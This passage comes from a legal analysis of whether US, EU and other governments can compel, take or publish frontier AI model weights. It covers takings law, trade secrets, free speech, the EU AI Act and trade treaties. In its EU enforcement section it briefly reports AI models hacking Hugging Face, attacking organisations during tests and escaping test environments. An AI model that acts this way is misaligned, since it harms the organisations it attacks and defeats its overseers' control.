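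The same method could work for weights. If a publisher claimed that a model had memorised its books, an expert might need to examine the model, and the judge could let the expert run it on the developer's own machines. Discovery can also require a company to hand material over, as it did when OpenAI had to turn over ChatGPT conversations. Even if the developer had to hand over its weights, the protective order would restrict what the other side could do with them, and the judge could require that side to delete any copies when the case ended.

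### Antitrust remedies

Antitrust law comes closer to forced sharing, because a court can order a company that has violated the law to help its competitors. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some of its data on how people use the results. He refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google has appealed.

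Mehta's order covers data that rivals can use to build a better search engine. It doesn't require Google to hand over the ranking systems it built with that data, and it makes nothing public. If a court took the same approach to an AI developer, it might order the company to share training data or user data, or to sell access to its model on fair terms. To justify ordering the company to publish its weights, the court would need to explain why narrower measures couldn't restore competition.

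A court would also first have to find that the developer had broken the law, because being far ahead of rivals isn't illegal in itself. The government sued Google in October 2020, and the court didn't order a remedy until almost five years later. If a case over a frontier model took as long, newer models would have overtaken that model long before the court ordered its publication.

### Contract terms and emergency economic powers

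An agency can ask for the weights when it negotiates a contract. Under federal purchasing rules, the government can get broad rights in software whose development it paid for, but it normally accepts a standard commercial licence for software a company developed at its own expense. Private investors have paid for most frontier models, so a developer could refuse to supply a copy or charge a great deal for one. Such bargaining can be difficult even over ordinary equipment, and Legal 500 lists the Pentagon's rights to the intellectual property it needs for repairs among the disputes over this year's defence bill.

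The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor tool for a president who wants to take weights from an American developer without negotiating. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the law lets him block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. It is the basis for most US financial sanctions, but it allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in an attack or armed hostilities against the United States. The law is better suited to stopping a developer from supplying weights to someone abroad, though even that use is uncertain because the developer could argue that a model falls under the law's exemption for "informational materials."

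### The June 2026 directive and the review framework

When the government intervened in frontier models in 2026, it tried to control who could use them and when. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials by finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Agencies would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). They would also help choose the trusted partners, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

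Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its temporary restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the same model. In a confidential letter, it required Anthropic to shut out all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

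The letter used an export-law procedure that lets officials tell a particular company it needs a licence for a particular export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The government could respond that foreign companies might use those answers for distillation. The article finds this unconvincing because the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

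By contrast, the article concludes that access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. Export law may therefore give the government a stronger basis for stopping a developer from sending its weights abroad than for cutting off foreign users of an online service, but it gives the government no power to demand the weights for itself. The June letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, although the restriction applied to foreigners from every country. Another company challenged the restriction in court on 23 June.

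On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress calls this arrangement a licensing system that is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what can happen to a company that resists. The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner noted. It is therefore unclear whether "access" ever means giving an agency a copy of the weights.

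The administration would struggle to make these requests binding. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from either an existing statute, which the June order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. A standing requirement to deliver weights to an agency would need the same kind of authority. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would provide it for the models it covers by letting the Secretary of Energy demand a copy of the weights directly.

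## Would publication be lawful, and what would be owed for it?

Lawfully obtaining a copy of a model's weights doesn't give a government the right to publish them. In the United States, officials would probably need a statute authorising publication, and the government would probably have to compensate the developer for its losses. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the closest precedents concern pesticides and cigarettes.

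### Why developers rely on secrecy

Developers protect their weights mainly as trade secrets, because copyright and patents do little for them. Copyright requires a human author, and Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a mathematical process produces the weights, whereas people write ordinary software. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court applied the human-author rule to an image that, according to its owner, a machine had made on its own. A developer could argue that its staff shape the weights by choosing the data and the training method, but they don't decide, or even know, what any particular weight will be.

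A patent covers an invention that is specific enough to describe in an application, but not an abstract idea such as the outline of a new algorithm. Musser argues that AI companies make most of their progress through better data, more computing power and practical know-how rather than through such inventions. To get a patent, a company must also explain its invention publicly, so a patent doesn't help if the company wants to keep the invention secret from rivals.

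Weights fit the definition of a trade secret well because they are extremely specific. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim specific information as a trade secret, such as a recipe that a rival could follow, than a general description of how they work.

Publication ends trade secret protection. The owner of a patent or copyright can publish its work and still sue people who copy it, but a developer whose weights became public would have no such right, even against a competitor that sold access to the developer's own model. The government could publish the weights under a licence, but if they are not protected by copyright, the licence's conditions might bind only people who had agreed to them.

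### Can an agency publish weights it already holds?

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An official who violates the Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. An agency that received weights for safety testing therefore couldn't post them online without such authorisation. A rival couldn't get them with a request under the Freedom of Information Act either, because that Act exempts trade secrets.

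The Trade Secrets Act's exception for authorised disclosures matters most. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that kind of regulation. A general power to manage its records isn't enough. The Court also held that a company can't sue under the Act, although it can ask a judge to review the agency's decision to disclose. A developer would have to seek that review before the weights were released.

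The Act does not stop Congress from passing a new law that requires publication. It covers federal officials but not state officials or companies, so a developer that published its own weights under an order would not break it. If a statute ordered publication, the developer would have to rely on the Constitution.

### When disclosure is a taking

Courts interpret "public use" in the Fifth Amendment broadly, and a plan to give everyone a useful model would probably qualify. The parties would instead argue about whether publication is a taking and, if so, how much compensation the government would owe.

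The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Pesticide makers had to send research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a product. The EPA could use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application, and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. The owner of a secret has the right to keep others from using it, and loses that right once others know it. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure, because the data were valuable for the advantage they gave Monsanto over competitors. The same reasoning would help an AI developer, which would also keep a working copy after publication.

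Monsanto won only in part, however. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the Court held that breaching this guarantee would be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee, and therefore no claim, for data it submitted before or after that period. Since 1978 the statute had specified how the EPA could use and disclose companies' data, so Monsanto knew the terms when it applied.

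Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients they added to each brand, and the state could publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down. Musser describes this as the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law destroyed the companies' property completely, which automatically made it a taking. The other thought this rule should apply only to land, but found that the law failed a more flexible test from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978).

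### How the tests apply to weights

The total-loss rule comes from cases about land. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must normally pay an owner when its rules leave his land with no economic value. Lucas had bought two beachfront plots and could no longer build on them.

For weights, the answer depends on what counts as the property. Publication destroys all of the property if it is the trade secret, but leaves some value if it is the model, because the developer can still run the model and sell access. The reasoning in Monsanto favours treating the secret as the property. But Hattingh knows of no one who has won a case on the theory that disclosure of a trade secret is automatically a taking. Only one of the two judges in the Philip Morris majority accepted that theory, so the case is consistent with Hattingh's statement, but it does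 show that a court might accept the theory.

A developer would therefore also rely on the Penn Central test. The test comes from a case in which New York City refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court found no taking, partly because the owners could still run the station at a profit. Judges applying the test look at the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

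Publishing a current frontier model would cause its developer severe economic damage, because competitors could sell access to the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. Publishing an old model might cost its developer almost nothing if better open-weight models were already available.

Expectations also favour the developer. Hattingh argues that a company couldn't reasonably expect California never to regulate summaries of AI training data, because the industry was new and states have long required businesses to disclose facts about their products. This argument is harder to make about weights, because companies have long relied on trade secret law to protect the formulas behind their products, and no US law gave developers notice that they might have to publish their models.

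The character factor, which Musser calls "often mysterious", broadly concerns how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property. Requiring every company to describe its safety tests looks like regulation, while publishing a company's main product for everyone to use looks more like taking a field to build a public road. The resemblance would be even closer if officials singled out one developer instead of applying a rule to the whole industry.

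All three factors therefore point towards a taking if the model is current. The developer could still lose, because judges weigh the factors case by case and have few precedents on trade secrets.

### What the government could say in reply

Monsanto lost the part of its takings claim that concerned data it had submitted without a promise of secrecy. Musser therefore suggests that lawmakers who want to be free to publish information later shouldn't promise secrecy when companies submit it. Some scholars think that making no such promise would defeat any takings claim.

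The reply would work best for models that companies haven't trained yet. If Congress required developers to deposit the weights of every new model and announced that it would publish them after three years, a company that then trained a model would know the terms. A company that had already trained its model would have had no warning, and it could also point out that it never submitted the weights in return for anything.

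How officials obtained the file would matter too. If they used the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, a developer could ask for the confidentiality that the statute offers, and its position would resemble Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't help it in the same way, because the Court held in Monsanto that this law punishes officials who disclose secrets without authority but doesn't guarantee that companies' data will stay secret.

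The government could also make publication a condition of selling the model. California can make a similar argument for its training-data law, because developers can choose whether to do business in the state. Hattingh finds the argument weaker for models that were on sale before the law existed, since their developers can't go back and choose differently.

The Supreme Court has limited such bargains. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), officials argued that raisin growers who didn't want to hand over part of their crop could sell something else. The Court replied that selling raisins isn't a special benefit that the government can withhold until people give up their property. It distinguished Monsanto as a case about a dangerous product that needed a permit.

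A frontier model that can find security flaws arguably has more in common with a pesticide than with raisins, so the government might be able to require a permit for it and attach conditions. The Court has required conditions on building permits to be connected to the harm the building would do. By that standard, a permit for a dangerous model could require inspection, but requiring publication would be hard to justify on safety grounds because it would give the model to more people. The United States, however, has no general permit system for frontier models.

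States have more freedom to restrict property when it threatens health or other people's property. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for them, to protect nearby apple orchards. The case would support an order to shut down a dangerous model, but it gives little support to publishing one. Musser thinks the health argument could help defend laws that require developers to share information about their safety testing, which is a much smaller demand. Massachusetts lost in Philip Morris even though it also had a health argument, about a product that kills many of its users.

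The government doesn't always have to pay for what it destroys in an emergency. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila as Japanese troops approached. It paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the depots, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to pay for them in United States v. Caltex (1952).

An AI emergency might be a wave of cyberattacks that only one company's model could help stop. Officials could then give copies of the model to hospitals, banks and power companies, or make the developer run it for them. Publishing the weights would also give them to the attackers. A court might therefore accept that the emergency justified taking the weights, but not that it justified publishing them.

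### How much would the government have to pay?

A developer would normally seek compensation from the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. Courts generally don't block an authorised taking beforehand if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. But if an official published the weights without authority, the developer might have no takings claim, since such claims generally require an authorised act. It would then need another basis for a lawsuit.

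A state that wanted to publish weights would have to provide a way to compensate their owner. Musser attributes the result in Philip Morris partly to the lack of one in the Massachusetts law. He suggests arbitration, because in Monsanto the Supreme Court approved a system that sent companies to an arbitrator before they could go to court. But in that system the competitor that benefited from the data paid for it. Everyone could use a published model, so taxpayers would probably have to pay.

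Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts base it on the owner's loss, not the public's gain, so a developer would not receive $50 billion just because a free model was worth that much to the public.

Market value is hard to determine because developers rarely, if ever, sell exclusive rights to a frontier model. Experts would have to estimate it indirectly, and their methods could give very different results. The following example is hypothetical. Suppose that:

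- training an equivalent model would now cost $1.2 billion
- with its weights secret, the model would earn profits of $4 billion this year and $2 billion next year, after which newer models would replace it
- after publication, it would earn $1 billion this year and $0.5 billion next year
- news of the publication would cut the company's value from $100 billion to $88 billion

The lost profits are $3 billion in the first year and $1.5 billion in the second. The calculation reduces them by 10% a year because money in the future is worth less than money today.

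| Method | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | Cost of training an equivalent model | $1.2 billion |
| Lost profit | $3 billion ÷ 1.1 + $1.5 billion ÷ 1.1² | About $4.0 billion |
| Fall in the company's market value | $100 billion − $88 billion | $12 billion |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. The government would probably argue for replacement cost, which is easy to document, but this method measures the wrong loss. The developer still has its model, and training an equivalent wouldn't restore its advantage because everyone would still have the published one. Replacement cost does give some idea of what a competitor would pay for a copy, though a competitor in a hurry might pay more.

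Lost profit is the measure closest to the reasoning in Monsanto, where the Court said a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. Courts usually don't compensate businesses for lost profits when the government takes only their land. But in Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States (1949), after the Army took over a laundry during World War II, the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

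It is hard to predict what would have happened if the weights had stayed secret. In the example, if a competitor were going to release an equally good open-weight model after one year, the second year's loss would disappear and compensation would fall to about $2.7 billion. The two sides would therefore dispute how long the developer's lead would have lasted.

The fall in the company's value is probably too high a measure of what the government would owe. Some of the fall would reflect investors' fear that the government would publish the company's next model too, and the government doesn't owe compensation for something it hasn't taken. But competitors could use what they learn from the published weights to build better models of their own, and two years of profits from a single model would not fully include that loss.

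### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over California's AB 2013 is testing some of these arguments, although it doesn't involve weights. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as who owns the data and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, notes that developers don't have to publish their weights or source code.

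xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a short summary of its own the next day. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a motion that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes. Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries without suing.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or that its methods for cleaning them were distinctive. It had also conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data.

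The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether publishing a real trade secret is a taking. Unlike xAI, a developer that had to publish its weights could point to a particular file that no competitor has. The ruling helps states that want general summaries, but it has little bearing on whether they could make developers publish weights.

xAI also argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It came closer to winning on this point. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed, although he didn't think it likely enough to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, because they help customers choose between models. This account of the ruling comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026),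 which reprints much of it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

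### Are weights speech?

Most of the legal debate about weights and free speech concerns whether the government can stop a developer from releasing its weights. But if weights are speech, the First Amendment could also protect a developer that wants to keep them secret, because it limits the government's power to make people speak.

The case against First Amendment protection is that weights don't communicate anything from one person to another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights.

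Mark and Scher rely on Bernstein v. Department of State, in which an academic wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. The Ninth Circuit sided with him in 1999 because he had used source code to communicate with other researchers. Mark and Scher read the decision as not extending this protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and they see weights as more like object code. But the precedent is weak because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision. Another appeals court held in 2001 that code can be both functional and expressive, and that the First Amendment covers the expressive part.

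On the other side, an article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and they model expressive activity. Bartholdi (2026) makes a related argument about model output in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. He compares a developer that chooses training data and sets guardrails to an editor, and relies on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies make expressive choices when they select and arrange posts.

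The fact that people can't read weights doesn't settle whether weights are speech. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, but a law against distributing songs would plainly restrict speech. However, a music file reproduces a performance that somebody chose to record, while a model writes new text in response to each user, and the developer hasn't seen or approved most of it. Comparing the developer to an editor is also a weaker argument against forced publication than against a law that dictates a model's answers. A developer that published its weights could keep every guardrail on its own service, even though other people could remove them from their copies.

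Other writers take positions in between. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* denies that a model's outputs are messages from its developer, but accepts that a law on weights could raise First Amendment issues. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises lawmakers to include free-speech protections in any licensing system for weights.

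### Would forced publication be compelled speech?

If weights aren't speech, an order to publish them raises no obvious free-speech problem. If they are, the result depends largely on which of three standards a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them as follows:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual standard when the government tells someone what to say. The government must have a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.
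- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the Central Hudson case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements that aren't unduly burdensome.

Courts have become less willing to use the lenient standard. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied it to uphold a warning about mobile phone radiation. But in 2024 the same court applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny for AB 2013, although he was inclined to see the required summaries as factual and uncontroversial.

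Weights fit the lenient standard poorly because they are the product itself rather than a statement about it. A list of training data is such a statement, and it helps customers compare models as a food label helps them compare meals. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it couldn't get what it wanted from documents or a confidential inspection. If it wanted everyone to be able to run the model, neither alternative would achieve that, but a court would still have to decide whether this goal is important enough to justify the order.

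The government could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring the developer to hand over the weights confidentially and then publishing them itself. The developer would no longer have to say anything to the public, and PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal distinguished direct disclosure to the public from reporting to the government. But this would strengthen the takings claim, because the government would be acquiring the developer's property and giving it away. The Trade Secrets Act would also apply, so the officials who released the weights would need clear authority from Congress to avoid committing a crime.

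## What can governments outside the United States demand?

European Union law expressly lets officials ask for access to a model's weights, a power the United States appears to lack. China, the UK and India have broad powers over data or property that could also cover weights, though lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes. None of these laws clearly permits publication. Because most developers of closed frontier models are American, a foreign government needs some leverage over the company before it can enforce a demand.

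### Access to weights under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models are those that can do many kinds of task, including all the leading language models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office.

The European Commission normally starts by requesting documents. According to its *Article 91* page, it can request the records that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. A court would probably not let the Commission use this power to get model weights, even though they might count as "information", because the Act covers access to the model itself in a separate article with its own conditions.

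*Article 92* of the EU AI Act contains that separate power. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can then request access through an API, the interface other software uses to send questions to a model, or through other technical means "including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

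The European Commission's rules for applying Article 92, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list weights among the things a request may cover, although the article itself doesn't mention them. The rules took effect on 10 August. A request may also cover the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change its internal state as it runs, and any access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions secret.

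"Access to model weights" could mean a supervised session on the developer's computers or a copy on the Commission's. The regulation leaves this to be decided case by case, but requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation. Evaluators can run most tests on the developer's computers, so the Commission would have a better case for a copy if it suspected the developer of tampering with the results.

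The Commission's power mentions only APIs, source code and "technical means", but implementing rules that extend it to weights seem defensible, because source code without the weights wouldn't let anyone test the model. A developer might still object that implementing rules can't add weights to the power.

Article 78 requires the Commission to keep any trade secrets it obtains confidential. The Commission may request only the data it strictly needs, and it must protect the data and delete them once they have served their purpose. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the United States has no such deletion rule. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which regulators get sensitive details in confidence, companies that build on a model get the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Publishing weights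 would contradict that design.

The Commission can't use its own implementing rules to override Article 78. One clause in those rules does let it disclose information that a company considers confidential, in proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. But the clause seems to be mainly about documents that someone needs for their defence. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and at least another week's notice.

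### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

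In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission responded to these accidents on 11 September, when a spokesman warned that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a model off the European market, but it wouldn't give the Commission the weights.

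On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted the Commission had learned of some from the press. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". It therefore seems not to have used Article 92 yet, and it is unclear how much access to weights it would insist on.

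It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Even on this view, a developer could keep its best model out of the Commission's reach by not selling it in Europe, as long as the model did no damage there.

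### Could the Anti-Coercion Instrument yield weights?

The EU has another law for resisting economic pressure from foreign governments. The European Parliament approved this law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, by 578 votes to 24 in 2023, according to European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*. The procedure has four stages:

1. The Commission has four months to examine whether a country is using trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or one of its members.
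2. The member states' governments have eight to ten weeks to decide whether this is coercion. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, and they must represent 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through talks.
4. If the talks fail, the Commission has six months to prepare countermeasures, which member states can block.

These time limits add up to about a year, although they are only indicative.

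In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs of 10% in a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat. EU leaders reportedly told the Commission to speed up its preparations for using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. But the EU had still never used it when the law firm Houthoff published *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* on 3 February 2026.

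One of the ten categories of countermeasure covers intellectual property. The EU could suspend rights held by the other country's nationals or restrict how they make money from those rights. Houthoff warns that the EU can sometimes treat a European subsidiary as foreign, so an American developer couldn't rely on a Dublin subsidiary for protection.

Suspending an intellectual property right makes copying lawful, but it doesn't supply anything to copy. If the EU suspended the copyright in an American film, Europeans could copy discs they already owned. The developer of a closed model has never given them the weights, so suspending its rights would help only someone who already had the file, perhaps because an employee had leaked it.

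Publication would also be hard to reconcile with the instrument's limits. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, and the Commission must end them if the coercion stops, but the publication of weights cannot be undone.

The EU could put more pressure on developers by restricting their services or excluding them from public contracts until they handed over their weights. But the instrument is meant to make a foreign government change its behaviour, and a private company's weights would have little to do with that. Restricting AI services would also hurt the European businesses that use them.

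### The Microsoft case

The European Commission has used competition law to make an American company share secrets. In 1998 Sun Microsystems complained that Microsoft was withholding information that Sun's server software needed to work properly with Windows. In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems. It fined the company €497 million and gave it 120 days to offer rivals the specifications that Windows computers and servers use to communicate. Microsoft could charge a reasonable fee and didn't have to reveal its source code.

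Microsoft argued that the specifications were valuable trade secrets. In September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the order, relying on earlier cases in which a dominant company had to license its intellectual property. Those cases require licensing only in exceptional circumstances. Rivals must be unable to compete without the information, and the refusal must threaten to eliminate effective competition and hold back products that customers want. The company must also have no objective justification for refusing.

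Microsoft had 120 days to comply but took more than three years. The Commission fined it another €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much, which a court later reduced to €860 million. Microsoft did not cut its fee for the secret information to a single payment of €10,000 until October 2007. Like the American case against Google, this case took too long to be much use against a frontier model.

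Microsoft had to explain how to connect to Windows, but it didn't have to hand over Windows itself. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to document its interfaces so that other companies' software could work with the model. An order to hand over weights would be more like making Microsoft hand over Windows. The Commission would also have to show that the developer was dominant, which would be difficult while several companies offer models of similar quality.

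A 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto makes it even harder to argue for compelled access to weights. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed the test for requiring access to platforms built for other companies' apps, but kept it for assets a company developed solely for its own business. A developer could argue that its closed weights are such an asset.

### Do trade treaties protect weights?

A government that forces a foreign company to disclose its weights might also break a trade agreement. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects trade secrets, which would include weights. But the article's general rule covers disclosure or use "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as breach of contract, and a government could argue that a law requiring publication isn't a commercial practice.

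TRIPS does restrict governments from disclosing the test data that companies submit for new medicines or farm chemicals. This special rule suggests that the treaty's general rule on secrets restricts governments less. Developers could reply that the general rule would be worthless if a government could publish any secret by passing a law. Even if they are right, only a government can bring a case under TRIPS. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

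Two newer agreements contain rules on source code:

| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, Canada and Mexico | Twelve countries when the UK joined in 2024, including Japan and Canada but not the United States |
| What a government can't require as a condition of selling or using software | Access to source code or an algorithm expressed in it | Access to source code |
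| Main exceptions | Specific investigations and court cases, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure | Software that isn't mass-market, software for critical infrastructure, and negotiated contracts |

Neither article mentions weights, which aren't source code in the usual sense because software loads them as data. The USMCA's wording on algorithms doesn't clearly cover weights either, because an algorithm must be a defined sequence of steps expressed in the source code. Developers could argue that the clauses exist to stop governments from demanding technology in return for market access, and that a model's weights contain most of its valuable technology. But the ordinary meaning of "source code" favours the government, and no trade tribunal appears to have decided the question.

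Even if the clauses covered weights, they would rarely matter for American models. The EU belongs to neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA. The UK belongs to the CPTPP, but it owes these duties only to companies from other member countries, and the United States is not a member. An American developer could therefore benefit from the clauses in Canada or Mexico, but not in the EU or the UK. Even in Canada, the USMCA would allow a regulator to examine weights in confidence for a specific investigation.

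### China, the United Kingdom and India

China has particularly broad powers over its own developers. Its Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which plainly includes weights. Under Article 35, companies must cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Officials need approval under strict procedures, but the article doesn't require a judge's approval. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret, so a developer that had handed over its weights might be unable to say so.

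China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators inspect services and require developers to explain their training data and algorithms. Officials must keep confidential any trade secrets they learn in these inspections, and the Data Security Law imposes a similar duty. On paper, Chinese law therefore also favours confidential access, but companies have little chance of resisting a determined government in court. These powers matter mostly for the models that Chinese companies keep closed, since officials can download the others.

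In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, but only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days. English courts have traditionally hesitated to treat information as property, so officials might have to seize the drives that hold the weights. The Act might justify emergency use of a model, but published weights would stay public long after the regulations lapsed.

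India's Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information on a computer, on grounds such as defence and public order. Anyone in charge of the computer must help or face up to seven years in prison. The Act defines information to include data, codes and software, so its wording could cover weights. But the power is mainly for surveillance, and using it to take a company's weights would go far beyond that purpose.

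### Where can a government enforce its orders?

A country's laws can apply to a company abroad, but its police can normally act only on its own territory. American courts generally don't collect other countries' fines. A foreign government's ability to enforce a demand therefore depends on what the company has within that government's reach.

A government has the most direct power over model weights when they are stored on servers in its territory. If a data centre in Frankfurt runs a model, it holds a copy of the weights, and German officials with a lawful order could seize the machines. Recovering a working model from them is a separate technical problem. A developer that feared a seizure could serve German customers from another country, though responses might be slightly slower.

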